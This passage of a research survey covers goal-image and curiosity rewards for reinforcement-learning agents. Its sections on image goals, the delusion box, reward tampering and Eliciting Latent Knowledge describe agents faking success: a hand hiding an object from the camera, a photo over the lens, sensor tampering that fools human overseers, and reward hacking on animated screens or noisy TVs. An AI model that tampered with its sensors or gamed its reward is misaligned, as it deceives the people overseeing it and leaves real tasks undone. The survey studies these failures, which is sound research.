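LEXA's temporal distance depends on its achiever, and the achiever's reward depends on the distance, so errors in one can affect the other. Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2022), in *Walk the Random Walk*, avoid this by training a network on random walks to predict whether two observations lie within a set number of steps of each other. Its output was reliable only for nearby situations. In a maze with four rooms, it drew the agent towards a goal on the other side of a wall. They fixed this by linking neighbouring situations into a map and counting the links along the shortest path, after which the agent reached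 almost all the goals. That test used the agent's position rather than images.

### Learning the value directly

The methods so far learn a reward and then use it to train a policy. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learned similarity can guide the choice of actions without a separate reward, if one side of the comparison includes the action.

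Their method takes a situation $s$ and action $a$ from a past attempt and trains a network to distinguish two kinds of image. One is an image that followed later in the same attempt. The program picks how many steps later at random, with short gaps more likely than long ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average gap is 100 steps. The other is an image from a random attempt. The best possible answer to this problem is the score

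$$f(s,a,s_g) = \log \frac{p(s_g \mid s,a)}{p(s_g)}$$

where $p(s_g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being in situation $s_g$ at a later time. Suppose that scenes with the mug in the sink make up 1% of all later images, but 4% of those that follow when the gripper closes on the mug and 0.5% of those that follow when it moves away. The scores are $\log 4 = 1.39$ and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so a policy that picks the action with the higher score grips the mug. The denominator is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice.

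In standard terms, $p(s_g \mid s,a)$ is a value function, the expected return from an action when the reward is the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The agent never has to compute that reward. It learns entirely by relabelling, which treats every later image in an attempt as an example of a goal that the agent reached.

The score averages over everything the agent did after the action, including attempts at other goals, so it doesn't measure how good the action would be if the agent then pursued this goal well. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still improves, up to a small error, but their proof assumes a perfectly trained network and a filter on the data. They left the filter out of the main experiments because it can hurt performance.

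They tested the method on simulated tasks with image goals. On two hard tasks, pushing an object and moving an object from one bin to another, it succeeded less than half the time, but the methods they compared it with made no progress. In another pushing experiment, its success rate fell from 75% with a fixed camera to around 35% with a camera that followed the robot's hand and didn't have the object in view at the start.

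### Very deep networks

Until recently, policies in this field used small networks, typically with two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained the contrastive method with up to 1,024 layers, using shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train. Compared with agents using four-layer networks, agents with deeper networks spent 2 to 5 times as much time near their goals when moving objects with a robot arm, more than 20 times as much in long mazes and more than 50 times as much when controlling a simulated humanoid.

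Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall, a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall, but 64 layers were not enough. Four-layer networks had apparently learned to judge closeness by straight-line distance, even through walls, while a 64-layer network's scores followed the route around the maze.

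Part of the gain came from better exploration. The researchers had one network collect experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both did badly, so depth couldn't make up for missing experience.

These agents learned from numbers describing their state, not from pixels. The humanoid policy received 268 numbers and the arm policy 17, whereas even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. The designers could also define a goal by only part of the state, such as a position on the floor, which isn't possible with an image. The results show that the contrastive method can benefit from much larger networks, but it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to camera images. Wang and colleagues also found that deeper networks helped little when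 the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings.

### Image goals in 2026

The OGBench benchmark tests how well agents reach goals when they learn from fixed recordings and can't practise. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes its pixel-based tasks, in which the agent controls a simulated robot using only 64-by-64-pixel images. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on these tasks. The table shows success rates for some of these methods, along with the best result on each task from any of the 13.

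| Task | Contrastive method | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Move one cube (three goals) | 33–47% | 68–80% |
| Move two cubes | 0% | 11% |
| Move three cubes | 0% | 4% |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 0% | 85% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 7% | 95% |

The puzzles show that current methods can combine many simple actions to match an image. Moving several loose objects is still very hard for them, and kitchens contain many. Agents that can practise might do better, but they would also have more chances to break things.

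Navigation is a more forgiving use of the same ideas on real robots. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a robot explores without a task, then learns from its recordings to reach places shown in images. Goals are relabeled much as in DISCERN, and the reward is 1 when the cosine similarity to the goal is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. This threshold makes success clear-cut, but it treats different places as the same if they look similar enough.

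All these methods assume that a person can supply a goal the policy will recognise. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, notes that this fails when the goal is unknown and the agent has to discover it, when nobody has a suitable way to encode it, or when it is too unlike the goals in training. Pappalardo's agent therefore receives no description of its goal and has several episodes to find out what earns a reward. It trains on goals of medium difficulty, judged by how well it does after it has had time to adapt. So far it has worked in small grid worlds with symbols instead of pixels.

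## What an image goal leaves out

A photograph of the mug in the sink records what one camera showed at one moment. Several situations can match it exactly or very closely without being what the owner wanted:

- The mug is in the sink but has a crack on the side facing away from the camera.
- The mug is in the sink, and the plates that used to be there lie in pieces on the floor, outside the picture.
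- The mug is still on the counter, but the arm has pushed the camera to an angle from which the mug seems to be in the basin.
- The mug could be anywhere, because a print of the goal photograph covers the lens.

A better measure of similarity doesn't help when two situations produce the same image. Let $o(s)$ be the image the camera records in situation $s$, and $g$ the goal image. If the reward is a function $f(o(s), g)$, any two situations with the same image get the same reward, whatever $f$ is. A reward could also use earlier images, which might show the plates falling, but the goal image doesn't indicate whether it matters that they fell.

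The agent may even earn more for the worse outcome. Suppose three plates are in the way. Moving them to a rack outside the picture takes 60 steps, and sweeping them onto the floor takes 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ if the agent uses the rack and by $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ if it uses the floor.

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed tidying a scene into a given state as a standard test for robots, and it discusses the limits of image goals. An object that isn't visible in the goal image could go anywhere out of view. It is also hard to show in an image that one object should be inside another, such as a mug in a closed cupboard.

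A goal image also shows details that aren't part of the goal. *RoboCat* (2023), a paper on a robot trained to follow goal images, mentions lighting and the positions of unrelated objects. If the image shows a sponge beside the tap, the robot can't tell whether its owner wants the sponge there.

### What the agent controls poorly

DISCERN's learned similarity deals with the lighting by favouring whatever the agent can control. On the cart and pole, however, DISCERN matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. Gravity only partly explains this. When the goal showed the pole hanging down, Warde-Farley and colleagues' autoencoder baseline matched both the cart and the pole, so at least those goals were achievable.

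The mutual information objective suggests another reason. Take the four goals from the previous section (sink, cupboard, table and counter), and suppose the arm has a different pose in each photograph. If the robot copies the pose but leaves the mug on the counter, the teacher can still identify the goal every time. The mutual information is already at its maximum of 2 bits, so moving the mug as well can't increase it.

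An agent trained this way might therefore disregard things that its owner cares about but that it controls poorly. In a kitchen, for example, a novice robot might disregard the coffee in a full mug or a cat on the counter. This is an inference from the objective and from a simulated pole, and Warde-Farley and colleagues did not test it. They present the same property as a strength, which it was with the fish in Seaquest.

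### The hand in front of the camera

The robot claw described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, comes from work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A program fits a reward function to the choices, the agent trains on that reward, and the person then compares new clips, selected where the program's predictions are least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

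The method worked less well for grasping, which Dharna and colleagues attribute to the single viewpoint. From that angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, and putting the hand in front takes far less skill. The agent could learn to do this without any concept of deception because clips that looked like grasping earned a higher reward.

*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object, because it had placed its hand between the object and the camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image as depth cues, but somebody first had to notice that depth was missing. The lines wouldn't show other missing information, such as how hard the hand was squeezing. An agent that compares its camera image with a goal image could learn the same trick with no person watching.

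### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask what an ideal agent would do if it could edit its own observations. Their agents consider every computer program that could explain their experience and choose the best possible plan, which no real computer could do. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and turns each true observation into whatever the agent has programmed it to show. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise.

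The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the reward might be as high as 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

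$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the agent has to assign at least a 67% probability to the box existing. If it already does well and $\bar r$ is 0.9, that probability has to be at least 91%.

The goal-seeking agent is the most like a robot with a goal image. It earns 1, only once, when its observations meet the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the arm needs 11 steps to put the mug in the sink, while the box can show the goal image after one. The agent will then use the box if its probability $P$ that the box will work is greater than $2^{1-11}$, or about one in a thousand. The threshold is this low mainly because the value falls so fast; with a discount factor of 0.99, it would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be almost certain the box will work, so it would use the box in either case.

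The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same image forever. Like the goal-seeking agent, it replaces its view of the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can change just the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many as possible of the programs that might describe its world. The box returns only what the agent told it to return, so using it rules out no further programs. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. Orseau also says the 2011 version could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. That version was designed for worlds without randomness,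 and Orseau says a later version for random worlds corrects the flaw.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. The argument that it won't deceive itself is convincing, but the agent avoids self-deception by having no task. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) describes its goal as exploring its world optimally, without rewards or a teacher. Such a robot would have no reason to leave the mug intact if it could learn something by breaking it.

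These results are informal arguments about ideal agents. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested ordinary learning agents in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, it earned a reward for relieving three artificial needs, which it could do by seeing new views, handling objects and opening doors. In some runs, it also had an action that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it.

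Under this reward, the best routes used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, so tampering alone was not the best policy. Metoyer proves that relieving the needs can never earn more than 0.75 per episode, and finds a route in each of 200 sampled layouts that solves the task and earns more. The agents failed to learn such routes, and their behaviour stayed close to random. A small penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run. This fix was possible because the designer knew exactly which action was tampering, whereas a robot arm can block a lens in many ways.

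### More cameras and more words

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem that arises from planning. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

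Adding cameras can reveal some of what a single image leaves out. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, and one behind the sink could show the crack in the mug. Batra and colleagues suggest giving the robot several images of the goal, from positions chosen to remove ambiguity. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also favour independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that produces misleading readings from every sensor.

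Extra cameras can strengthen the incentive to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent that needs its camera's images to act has some reason to keep that camera clear. If the reward comes from a separate camera that the agent doesn't use, the agent can cover that camera without hindering itself.

Words can express some things that a picture can't, such as "leave the plates where they are". In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that receive goal images made from an instruction and the current view. Adding a visual goal to the text improved results at every task length from one to five steps. Success depended mostly on whether the image showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9) and hardly at all on photorealism.

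Goals from the best-known image generators worked badly on long tasks. One policy completed 4.4% of five-step tasks with goals from Gemini 3 Pro Image, and 30.9% with goals from a smaller model that first marks where the object is and where it should go. General-purpose editors sometimes add objects or make changes nobody requested, and a policy may treat these as part of the goal. These tests mainly measured whether the robot completed the task, so a high score wouldn't rule out damage elsewhere. Batra and colleagues note that language is usually ambiguous too. Even a clear instruction about the plates requires some way of checking them.

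They also suggest letting the robot explore the kitchen in both desired and undesired states, so that it can learn which differences matter. The owner would then have to set up the undesired states, perhaps including one with broken plates.

### Learned success detectors

A success detector learns from many labelled images, so it can learn that the sponge's position doesn't matter. Singh and colleagues had their robot keep asking the user for labels to limit the detector's mistakes on unfamiliar images. Otherwise, the examples of failure would have to cover every kind of situation the policy could reach.

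*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, remedies this without such labels. It regularly retrains the detector, using every situation the policy visits as an example of failure. If the policy finds a strange arm position that the detector wrongly classifies as success, that position is soon included in the failure examples.

The method also labels real successes as failures. Suppose the detector trains on 100 of the user's success images and 100 of the robot's images, which are labeled as failures. If the robot's images look just like the user's, the detector's best estimate of the probability of success is 0.5 for each image. This can still be higher than its estimate for an obvious failure, so the robot can learn. But a printed success image placed over the lens would also get 0.5.

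Engineers still collect many of the examples by hand. For *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers steered the robot through each task and pressed a button when it succeeded. For some tasks, they added images that the detector was likely to misjudge. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate detector for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg, and gives a reward of 1 when the detector's output exceeds 0.85. The images come from cameras on the robot's wrist, which can show a peg in a hole but not what has happened elsewhere in the room. Training one detector per task also requires much of the work that image goals were meant to avoid.

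### Rewarding what the agent believes

The reward could instead depend on what the agent infers about the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and that the designer define the goal in terms of that model. The mug robot would then gain nothing by covering the lens with a photograph, because its model would record that it had put the photograph there.

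Hibbard proves this for a small example. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable, which it can infer from two variables it observes. It can also overwrite its observations. But the environment has a 1% chance of changing unexpectedly at each step, so without true observations the agent's estimate would get worse, and a pure guess averages only 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its sensors alone. In a fully predictable world, it would lose this reason to keep observing once its model was accurate.

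The proof covers only that example, and Hibbard acknowledges that the designer's description of the goal may not match anything in the learned model. The model also has to be accurate, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Even if the model is accurate, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in the first of two states. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining changed the format, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. The beliefs also contain only what the agent can infer from its observations and actions, so they may not include the crack in the mug.

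*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about interpreting such beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider training a "reporter", a network that answers questions using the prediction model's internal calculations. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the model has inferred, or to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both kinds answer correctly throughout training, but the second would answer that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool people.

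One group of proposals in *ELK prize results*, from an Alignment Research Center contest, tries to encourage the first kind by using pairs of worlds with identical camera images. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, and the proposals reward reporters that respond to the difference. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still treats distinguishing these cases as a research problem. A reliable reporter could confirm that the mug is really in the sink, but the owner would have to ask separately about the plates.

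## Curiosity and novelty as rewards

An agent that practises reaching the situations shown in images first has to find situations worth reaching. Random movement finds few of them. For example, a robot arm moving randomly above a counter may never open a drawer. Curiosity rewards encourage the agent to find more. One kind rewards the agent for situations it predicts badly, and the other for situations unlike those it has already seen.

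### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the one from the first section, $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a situation. Suppose a robot can look at a cupboard, which always looks the same, or at a television showing static, with 100 pixels that are each randomly black or white.

The robot gets a reward of 1 for its first look at the cupboard, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth, for a total of 18.6 over 100 looks. The television can show $2^{100}$ different images, about $10^{30}$, so the robot practically never sees the same one twice. Each look at the television counts as a first visit and gives a reward of 1, for a total of 100 over 100 looks. After 10,000 looks, the totals are about 199 for the cupboard and 10,000 for the television.

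Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and Murphy also calls it a stochastic trap. With a real camera, small changes in the light would make every image of the cupboard new as well, so the reward would never fade anywhere. Somebody therefore has to decide which images count as the same.

### Flowers in Pokémon Red

Dharna and colleagues describe how a developer named Whidden made that decision for an agent playing Pokémon Red. The game's world is large, and earning a badge may take tens of thousands of actions. Whidden's program shrank each screen and compared it with the screens it had stored. If none was a close match, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

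This worked well at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room. Once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water and flowers and moving characters kept producing screens with no close match. If ten such elements can each appear in four ways, they can form more than a million different screens. The agent could collect rewards more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town.

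Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent no longer earned rewards for watching the animations, and it explored the rest of the map. This fix works when going somewhere new changes the image more than the distractions do. In the kitchen, sunlight often changes far more of the image than a falling mug does, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sunlight would also exclude the mug.

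Comparing better features instead of pixels might help. An agent that registers only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape, wouldn't get stuck watching them. But Dharna and colleagues warn that the agent may then look for endless novelty in the new features. A kitchen robot whose features list objects and their positions would ignore sunlight, but it could rearrange 20 pieces of cutlery in 20 slots in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. It was also easy to see that the flowers caused the problem, and Dharna and colleagues expect causes to be harder to find in more complex tasks.

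### Prediction error

Another approach trains a network to predict the result of each action and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why the network shouldn't predict pixels. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze could never predict where each leaf will be, so it would keep getting rewarded for watching them, even though they don't matter to it.

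Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), first turns each image $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$. To learn these features, a network looks at two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with this guess, so training gives the network no incentive to record them. A second network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$, and the reward is

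$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and one of the features gives the mug's position. The first time the robot pushes the mug, the network predicts 0 and the true value is 0.6, so the reward is 0.18. After several pushes, the network predicts 0.5 and the reward is only 0.005. The agent can then earn more by trying something else.

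Pathak and colleagues gave their agents grey images of 42 by 42 pixels, with the last four stacked. With curiosity as its only reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. This isn't easy to do by chance, because a long jump can require the same action up to 12 times in a row. In a 3D maze based on the game Doom, an agent learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and it could still do so on a new map with different textures.

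The features may leave out things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include these things, but the network only has to guess the agent's own action, and an approaching vehicle may not help with that.

The features also don't solve the noisy-television problem if the agent can operate the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which the agent had a remote control. A change on the screen then helps to show which action the agent took, so the features have to record the screen, but what appears on it is still unpredictable. This is the kind of shift that Dharna and colleagues warn about.

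Even with a perfect predictor, an agent keeps earning reward from random events. Suppose the reward is the surprise of an outcome, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave it. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the agent earns 1 bit on every toss, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin. With a perfect model, the average reward is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how random it is. For a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the average is only 0.08 bits.

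The oldest remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. An agent tossing a fair coin would soon stop earning rewards, because it can't improve on predicting heads with a probability of 0.5. But in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure such improvement.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid the coin problem by giving the network something to predict that has no randomness in it. They set up a network with random weights and never train it. It turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce these numbers for the images the agent has seen, and the reward is its error:

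$$r = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

The numbers are arbitrary, but the same image always produces the same ones, so the second network's error on a familiar image can shrink towards zero. Its error is usually larger on an unfamiliar image because it hasn't trained on anything similar. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the second network on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture grew.

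"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of data indicates that a situation is new. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness and the problem of an inadequate model, because the predicting network can be as large as the network it predicts and sees the same image.

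The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and few rewards. With the RND reward alone, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Their game scores also rose, because they needed objects such as keys to reach new rooms. Agents trained with both the RND reward and the game's own reward scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for agents trained with the game's reward alone and 4,753 for an average human player. In another game, Pitfall!, the agents found no positive rewards.

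Burda and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical agent whose reward was its error in predicting the next image. It scored only 400 on Montezuma's Revenge and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The test software sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. Moving between rooms therefore kept producing prediction errors, and so rewards, as watching a noisy television would.

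RND's reward eventually disappears as the second network improves. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) considers this a serious drawback, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the speed of this decline isn't well defined, since it depends on how the network learns. A designer can calculate in advance that a $1/\sqrt{n}$ reward will be 0.1 on the hundredth visit, but can't do the same for RND. Static also keeps producing new images, so the reward for seeing it fades only as fast as the second network generalises from old static to new static.

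The method is also poor at long-term planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. The agents rarely did this, because opening a nearby door gave them an immediate reward.

Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these interactions keep earning a high reward because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The behavior is harmless in a game, but similar habits could harm a robot and its surroundings, as a later section discusses.

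### Ensemble disagreement

LEXA's explorer, described earlier, uses several networks and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, write this reward as a variance:

$$r_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[g_i(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed description of the image, $a_t$ is the action and $g_i$ is the prediction of network $i$. In the earlier drawer example, the three predictions (0, 5 and 10 centimetres) have a variance of 16.7. After the robot has pulled the handle a few times, the networks all predict about the same distance, so the reward disappears.

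The disagreement reward also disappears in front of the noisy television. The best guess for a pixel that is randomly black or white is the grey halfway between, and with enough data every network learns to predict it. The networks are then wrong about every pixel but agree with each other. Disagreement is therefore a better measure than prediction error of what the agent can still learn. However, it can miss things the agent has yet to learn. If all the networks wrongly predict that a cupboard is locked, the agent earns no reward for planning to try the door.

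### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The second family rewards the agent for visiting situations that are as varied as possible, as measured by their entropy. It doesn't use predictions of what will happen.

Calculating the entropy requires the probability of each situation, which is hard to estimate for images. A method called APT uses distances instead. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers $z$, compares it with a random batch of past images, and finds the $K$ that are closest. The reward is

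$$r_t = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \|z_t - z_j\|$$

In parts of the space that the agent visits often, the nearest neighbours are close and the reward is low. With $K = 2$, the reward is −3.9 for distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.7 for distances of 1 and 2. The agent therefore keeps moving to places where it has rarely been, even if it can already predict everything that happens there. A related method, Proto-RL, groups past images into clusters and measures distances to the cluster centres, which represent all of the agent's experience better than a random batch does.

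The agent's reward depends on what $z$ contains. Whidden's program also looked for near neighbours, using shrunken screens as $z$, and it rewarded the agent for seeing flowers. If most of the numbers in $z$ describe the robot's arm, the agent will earn more reward by waving the arm into new poses than by moving the mug.

### Curiosity as a design choice

None of these rewards specifies a task, but a person still decided what counts as interesting. Whidden chose a threshold, and Pathak and colleagues chose features that depend on the agent's own actions. The designer wants an agent that learns about its surroundings, and the formula is a proxy for that, so the agent that watched the flowers was reward hacking in the ordinary sense. Even Orseau's ideal knowledge-seeking agent needed a second version to stop it watching static forever.

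The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it covers fixed rewards and a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns. This change gives some protection, since many sources of easy reward eventually stop giving it. It also makes failures harder to foresee, because an engineer can't tell from the formula which situations will still earn a reward after a million steps.

Settings that seem minor also matter. Burda and colleagues let the agent count curiosity rewards that come after a "game over". Otherwise, losing would mean giving up all future curiosity rewards, and the agent might become too cautious. With this setting, losing only means spending time replaying a familiar beginning, and agents trained only on curiosity explored more rooms. But the same setting would be a mistake for the game's own reward, because an agent could find a reward near the start and collect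 it repeatedly by losing on purpose.

Fixing all these faults would produce an agent that explores well, but Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without any extrinsic reward may develop policies that don't match human intent.

### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

By 2021 researchers had proposed many curiosity formulas, but had tested them on different tasks with different learning algorithms. Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare them fairly. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each. An agent first explores for up to 2 million steps without a task, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task from that task's reward. A score of 100% means it does as well as an agent trained only on the task for 2 million steps.

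None of the eight methods came close to solving the benchmark. The best scored 40% to 70%, and most lost 20% to 50% of their performance when learning from images instead of exact positions and speeds. APT and Proto-RL did best with exact positions and speeds, and ICM did best with images. In 9 of 18 comparisons, the results stayed the same or got worse as the agent explored for longer, which is worrying for an approach whose main attraction is that exploration needs no human labour.

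Much of the trouble came from what the agents kept from the first phase. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) point out that a policy trained on curiosity rewards has learned to pursue those rewards, which the second phase no longer gives. A world model instead describes how the body moves, which doesn't change with the task. The table shows average scores on the 12 tasks from images.

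| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No world model, no exploration phase | 17.7% |
| No world model, exploration by disagreement | 39.0% |
| World model, no exploration phase | 28.2% |
| World model, exploration by disagreement | 76.6% |
| Full method of Rajeswar and colleagues | 93.6% |

Exploration by disagreement added 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. The full method uses a different surprise reward, plans ahead with the world model, and keeps only some of what the agent learned while exploring. It always discards the estimates of future reward, because they predict curiosity rewards. For the arm, it also discards the policy, because the arm earns a reward only near a target, and a policy that has learned to seek out distant situations may carry it past the target.

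The arm, which is the body most like the mug robot, benefited least from curiosity. Data from random movements prepared it better than data from prediction-based or entropy-based rewards. Rajeswar and colleagues also say that the benchmark has become too easy in one respect, because the surroundings are almost identical in both phases. A score of 94% therefore shows that an agent can learn from images how one body moves and then use that knowledge in the same place, but it is little evidence that the agent could do so in a different kitchen.

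### Rewarding open futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, propose a curiosity reward that doesn't fade to zero. Their method, C-TeC, trains a network much as Eysenbach and colleagues do for image goals, to recognise which later situation belongs to the same attempt as a given situation and action. It describes the present as $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ and a later situation as $\psi(s_f)$, and training brings the two closer together when they belong to the same attempt. The reward is the distance that remains:

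$$r_t = \|\phi(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_f)\|$$

The agent therefore gets the most reward for actions that reveal little about what will follow. With a perfect network, the average reward for an action is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what follows it and what the agent encounters overall. Suppose the agent has spent equal time in four rooms. It receives −2 bits for an action that always leads to the same room and 0 for one that is equally likely to lead to any of the four, so it prefers the latter.

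Static doesn't affect this preference. It makes the future harder to predict, which raises the reward, but it also makes each future image rarer in the agent's experience, which lowers the reward by the same amount. In a noisy-television test, C-TeC performed equally well with and without the noise.

C-TeC agents visited more situations than RND and ICM agents in two mazes and an object-moving task. With C-TeC, a simulated humanoid learned to jump over the wall of a U-shaped maze, which no other method in the comparison discovered. C-TeC also unlocked more achievements in Craftax, a survival game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. Mohamed and colleagues leave learning from pixels to future work.

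### Twenty-four objectives compared

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far, testing 24 intrinsic rewards in one world-model system. Nine reward curiosity, including a low-compute version of learning progress that compares the current network's error with that of a slowly updated copy. Four reward entropy, and 11 reward the agent's control over what happens.

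In each run, the agent explores using only its intrinsic reward. A separate part of the system uses the task's reward to learn a policy inside the world model, without affecting where the agent explores or what the world model learns. Keller and colleagues compare this policy with one from the same system trained on the task in the usual way. The designer still has to supply a reward for the task, but the agent doesn't need to practice it.

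On 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agent used sensors in its body instead of a camera, many of the 24 rewards did as well as ordinary training. In Craftax, where the agent learned from images, the best reward reached only 51%. Progress in Craftax depends on long chains of actions, such as gathering materials to make a tool needed for the next step. The best reward was also one of the simplest, plain prediction error on the world model's features.

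Curiosity also worked well from images on the simulated walker, so images alone don't explain the gap. Keller and colleagues attribute it to the nature of the game. This is plausible, although the Craftax experiments also differed in the actions available, the size of the world model and the length of training.

They also measured how much an agent benefits from exploring before it practises the task. The table gives the average gain over an agent that starts from scratch and practises the same amount, as a percentage of the score from full training on the task. It covers the walker and Craftax, with three kinds of world model.

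| Reward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Prediction error, world model's features | 17.7 |
| Prediction error, ICM features | 12.8 |
| C-TeC | 0.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 |
| RND | 20.1 |
| RND combined with novelty within the episode | 23.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, variant of APT | −1.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, Proto-RL | 25.8 |

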